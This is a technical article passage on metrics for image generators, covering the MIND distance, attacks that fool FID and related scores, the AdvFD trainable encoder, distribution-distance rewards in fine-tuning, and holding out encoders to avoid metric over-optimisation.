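$$\mathrm{MIND}=\frac{3d}{nM}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(x_{i,(j)}-y_{i,(j)}\bigr)^2$$

Here x_{i,(j)} is the j-th smallest value among the generated features projected onto direction i, and y_{i,(j)} is the same for the real ones. There are d features, n images in each set and M directions. The factor 3d only brings the values to roughly the same scale as FID. For the coin toss and the standard normal, where FD is zero, the average squared gap is about 0.40, so MIND is about 1.2.

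MIND relies on sorting, which is much faster than working with large covariance matrices and needs fewer images. It reliably distinguished generated images from real ones with 5,000 samples, whereas FID needed more than 10,000. MIND scores from 5,000 samples also correlated closely with FID computed on 50,000.

The researchers then tried to fool several metrics. They started with 4,096 copies of a single image, the most extreme form of collapse, and adjusted the pixels of each copy, without visible changes, until the features came close to a set of features with the mean and covariance of the real data. FID fell to 11.2% of its starting value, MMD with a Gaussian kernel to 12.2%, and MIND to 31.1%. MIND was more robust, but it still fell by more than two thirds. The attack targeted only the mean and covariance, so one aimed at MIND itself would presumably lower it further.

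A distance that compares full distributions also misses differences that its encoder doesn't capture. Van Assel, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026), in *Generate in Reconstruction Space, Match in Semantic Space*, trained one-step generators on the Sinkhorn divergence, a smoothed measure of how far one set of features has to move to match another. Training on Inception features gave competitive FIDs but visibly worse pictures than training on features learned without labels.

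They explain this by splitting the evaluation distance E into three parts:

$$E=L+(E-T)+(T-L)$$

L is the training loss on a small batch, and T is the distance that L estimates, measured in the training features with unlimited data. The gap E − T comes from using different encoders for training and evaluation, and T − L comes from the small batch. Using Inception for both training and evaluation removes the first gap, but only because the evaluation then misses the same faults as the training. It also widened the second gap, since the pairing of generated and real features was less stable with Inception. Van Assel and colleagues found that this stability predicted the generator's quality, so developers can use it to choose an encoder before a full training run.

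### What several encoders still miss

When the loss uses several encoders, a fault goes uncorrected only if none of them detects it. This is why adding MAE to SigLIP2 repaired much of the damage in JiT-L.

Using several encoders still leaves blind spots. To a first approximation, Inception alone misses at least 194,560 independent small changes to a 256 × 256 picture, and three encoders with 2,048 features each would miss at least 190,464. The encoders can also share a weakness. For example, FD-loss shrinks each picture to 224 × 224 pixels for SigLIP2 and MAE, so both lose some of the finest detail.

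Other faults would go undetected no matter how many encoders the loss used. FD-loss pools images from all the classes, so a generator that drew cats when asked for dogs, and dogs when asked for cats, would have the same distance as one that drew the right animal. The loss also doesn't penalise copying training images, or differences that leave the mean and covariance of every encoder's features unchanged.

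Adding more encoders to the loss would probably remove some of the remaining faults, but it would use more memory and leave fewer encoders for evaluation.

### An encoder that changes during training

*AdvFD*, published in August 2026, adds an encoder that keeps learning, much like the discriminator in a GAN. It starts as a copy of Inception, and training alternates between two steps:

1. The generator takes a step to reduce the Fréchet distances in the three frozen encoders, plus a weighted distance in the trainable encoder, whose parameters stay fixed.
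2. The trainable encoder takes a step to increase its own distance between real and generated images, while the generator stays fixed.

The encoder takes one step for every two generator steps. It enters the loss after 1,000 steps, and its weight rises over the next 4,000.

The lamp example shows how this can help. The feature was z = a + 10b, where a is brightness and b is speckle, and a dim, speckled picture had the same value as a real one, z = 1. If the encoder changes to z = a + 5b, real pictures still have z = 1, but the faulty one has z = 0.75. The loss is no longer zero, so the generator can't keep using the old combination of a dim lamp and speckle.

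Changing the encoder can also reveal differences that don't appear in the mean and covariance of a fixed encoder's features. The coin toss and the standard normal have an FD of zero when the feature is the value itself. If the encoder squares the value, the coin toss always gives 1, while the normal's square has mean 1 and variance 2, so the FD becomes 2.

But the encoder could also increase the distance without finding any new difference, by making all its features larger. Multiplying them by c multiplies FD by c². In the earlier one-feature example, where the real standard deviation is 1 and FD is 0.5, multiplying every feature by 10 raises FD to 50.

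*AdvFD* prevents this by whitening the features, which means rescaling them by the statistics of the real images:

$$\bar\psi(x)=(\Sigma_r+\epsilon I)^{-1/2}\bigl(\psi(x)-\mu_r\bigr)$$

ψ(x) is the encoder's output, and μ_r and Σ_r are the mean and covariance of that output over real images. The small constant ε, set to 0.001, prevents division by nearly zero. In the example, whitening divides the enlarged features by the real standard deviation of 10, which returns FD to 0.5 (ignoring ε). Enlarging all the features now achieves nothing, because the distance is in units of the real images' own variation. The cancellation isn't exact in practice, because of ε and because the software estimates the real statistics with running averages that lag behind the encoder. The encoder therefore learns slowly, so that the averages can keep up.

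The table shows results for JiT-B. Every version includes FD-loss with Inception, SigLIP2 and MAE.

| Version | FID | FDr6 | Held-out ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FD-loss alone | 1.00 | 5.53 | 8.45 |
| AdvFD | 0.79 | 3.92 | 6.03 |
| AdvFD without whitening | 10.69 | 58.50 | 40.54 |
| AdvFD, whitening only the frozen encoders | 13.49 | 28.32 | 21.66 |
| Additional Inception encoder, kept frozen | 1.62 | 11.02 | 8.71 |
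| AdvFD, encoder starting from random weights | 0.85 | 5.69 | 7.63 |
| FD-loss with a PatchGAN discriminator | 0.90 | 5.57 | 8.90 |
| FD-loss with a DMD-style critic | 1.77 | 5.90 | 6.75 |

AdvFD improved the held-out ratio, lowering it by 29%, and also lowered the average over the three encoders in the loss from 2.61 to 1.81. Without whitening, the trainable features grew by several orders of magnitude and the images degraded badly. Using a frozen copy of the same additional encoder made all three scores worse than FD-loss alone, so the benefit came from training the encoder.

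Of the two alternatives, PatchGAN, a discriminator that judges small patches of an image, improved FID but worsened the held-out ratio. Adding a discriminator therefore doesn't always remove the faults that fixed encoders miss, although Mathiasen and Hvilshøj had hoped it would. The DMD-style critic, borrowed from a method for speeding up diffusion models, improved the held-out ratio but worsened FID.

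Inception worked best as the trainable encoder, even though generators exploit it easily. Starting from SigLIP or MAE gave held-out ratios of about 7.4. *AdvFD* argues that the weakness comes from keeping an encoder fixed, not from Inception's design, and the result for the frozen copy supports this. The comparison between encoders is uneven, though, because memory limits let the researchers adapt SigLIP and MAE only through a small set of added parameters, while they retrained all of Inception.

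The held-out ratio also fell for larger JiT generators, from 5.46 to 3.20 for JiT-L and from 4.44 to 2.93 for JiT-H. For pMF-H it fell only from 2.69 to 2.50. This fits the earlier evidence that JiT was more prone to Fréchet hacking, so there was more for the new encoder to correct.

The evaluation has important gaps. It includes no human study, so the claim that the pictures look better rests on selected samples. It also does not check for memorisation, which matters more here than for FD-loss because the trainable encoder receives real photographs throughout training and might pass on details of them. The researchers compared four weights for the new term on all three scores, including the held-out ratio. If that ratio influenced their choice, it is no longer a fully independent test. All the experiments used only ImageNet, at 256 × 256 pixels.

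### Distribution distances as a restraint

A distribution distance can also limit the damage from training on some other reward. In October 2026, Passaro and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to raise its GenEval score for following prompts. They kept the usual penalty on changes to the model's sampling steps, which discourages drift, and added a reward for staying close to the original model's distribution of pictures.

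One version uses an MMD based on distances between pictures. An image x gets the additional reward

$$r(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\lVert x-x'\rVert^{b}-\mathbb{E}_{y}\lVert x-y\rVert^{b},\qquad 0<b<2$$

where x′ comes from the current model and y from the original. The first term rewards being different from the model's other pictures, and the second penalises being far from the original model's pictures. Suppose the original model draws dogs, at +1, and cats, at −1, equally often, but fine-tuning has raised the share of dogs to 90%. With b = 1, a dog gets 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 and a cat gets 1.8 − 1 = 0.8, so training restores some of the cats.

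Another version uses the Fréchet distance, with the same formula as the FIDgrad reward. A third rewards only diversity, which it measures with DreamSim, a perceptual distance trained on human judgements of similarity.

Passaro and colleagues compared models at the first snapshot that reached a given GenEval score, so that a model couldn't look more diverse merely because it had learned less of the task. The original model had a GenEval score of 0.63 and a diversity of 0.302. At a GenEval score of 0.96, diversity was 0.174 with the usual penalty alone, 0.196 with the MMD version and 0.225 with the DreamSim version. The average Fréchet distance from the original model's pictures for the same prompt was 119.9 with the usual penalty and 110.8 with the MMD version.

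The additional reward therefore helped, but the MMD version still lost about a third of the original diversity. It added only 3–9% to the time per training step. The MMD version needs no encoder because it works directly on the generator's compressed images. A faint artefact may barely change a compressed image, so this version probably protects variety better than fine detail. It also preserves any biases of the original model, because that model is its reference.

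### Learning a reward from real images

Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, published in June, use a discriminator to supply the reward itself. They first train it to tell real images from those of the original generator, and then keep it fixed. If D(x) is the discriminator's probability that image x is real, the reward is

$$r(x)=\log\frac{D(x)}{1-D(x)}\approx\log\frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)}{p_{\text{model}}(x)}$$

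They then apply reinforcement learning with a penalty on the KL divergence from the original generator. If the reward and the penalty have equal weights, the optimal distribution is proportional to p_model(x) exp(r(x)). With a perfect discriminator, this equals p_real(x).

Suppose real images are half dogs and half cats, but the model draws 80% dogs and 20% cats. A perfect discriminator gives a cat image a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2) = 0.71 of being real. The reward is the log of the odds, so a cat gets log(0.5/0.2) = log 2.5 = 0.92 and a dog gets log(0.5/0.8) = log 0.625 = −0.47. Multiplying the model's share of cats by 2.5 and its share of dogs by 0.625 gives 50% of each.

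The discriminator is a linear layer on frozen DINOv2 features, so it can correct only what DINOv2 represents. In theory, the KL penalty favours the smallest change that makes the features match the real ones, and leaves everything DINOv2 can't detect unchanged. FD-loss has no such penalty, so its changes can add new faults that DINOv2 can't detect.

Without guidance, FID fell from 9.38 to 2.62 for SiT, although the reward did not use Inception. The Fréchet distance on DINOv3 fell from 88.2 to 19.3, but DINOv3 is closely related to the training encoder. With guidance, the gains were smaller, and FID rose slightly for two of the four generators. For every generator, four preference models rated the images higher after training. Beltran-Velez and colleagues did not run a human study.

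Giving the reward too much weight undid the gains. The distance on DINOv2 was lowest when the reward had 5 to 10 times its theoretical weight. At 20 times, the generated images covered less of the variety in real images, and at 40 times the generator collapsed. This rise and fall in quality resembles the over-optimisation of reward models that Gao and colleagues measured. The discriminator learned to recognise the original generator's faults and doesn't adapt as the generator changes, so at high weights it can fail like any other fixed reward for single images.

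The choice of features strongly affected the results. A discriminator trained from scratch reached 95% accuracy but gave the worst results, perhaps because it relied on artefacts that had little to do with quality. Frozen Inception features improved FID for the generator REPA only from 6.43 to 5.68, while DINOv2 features brought it down to 2.14. Inception was a poor basis for a fixed critic here, but it was the best starting point for a changing one in *AdvFD*. However, retraining all of DINOv2 as the discriminator worked less well than keeping it frozen at the theoretical weight, so letting an encoder change doesn't always help.

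### When the check becomes a target

Any of these checks can become an optimisation target. The paper that introduced FDr6 as a broader measure than FID also trained generators on three of FDr6's six encoders. A held-out encoder stops being independent once someone adds it to the loss or uses it to choose between models.

One way to limit exploitation is to use an adaptive critic, which leaves the generator no permanent blind spot. But the critic in *AdvFD* starts from Inception and changes in small steps, so it explores only a limited range of features. It can also miss a fault that appears late in training. Because the generator has trained against the critic, the critic's final distance isn't a trustworthy score, and evaluation still needs a separate measure.

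A second response is to keep some metrics out of both training and selection. Developers could use one set of encoders in the loss and another to choose settings and snapshots, then apply a third set and human votes once, at the end. Passaro and colleagues' rule for choosing snapshots also helps, because it depends on the task reward and not on the diversity scores they report. However, few encoders differ enough to fill three sets, and a public benchmark can't stay unused for long. Even if each team of researchers looks at the final score only once, the next team will build on whichever method scored best.

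Early stopping is the simplest response. In the JiT-B run where the Inception ratio kept falling while the CLIP ratio rose, a developer monitoring CLIP could have kept the earlier snapshot. Choosing a snapshot this way optimises CLIP far less than training on its gradient would, but CLIP is then no longer fully independent, so the final comparison should use another encoder or human votes. Early stopping also doesn't remove faults that appeared before the CLIP ratio began to rise, or faults that CLIP can't detect.
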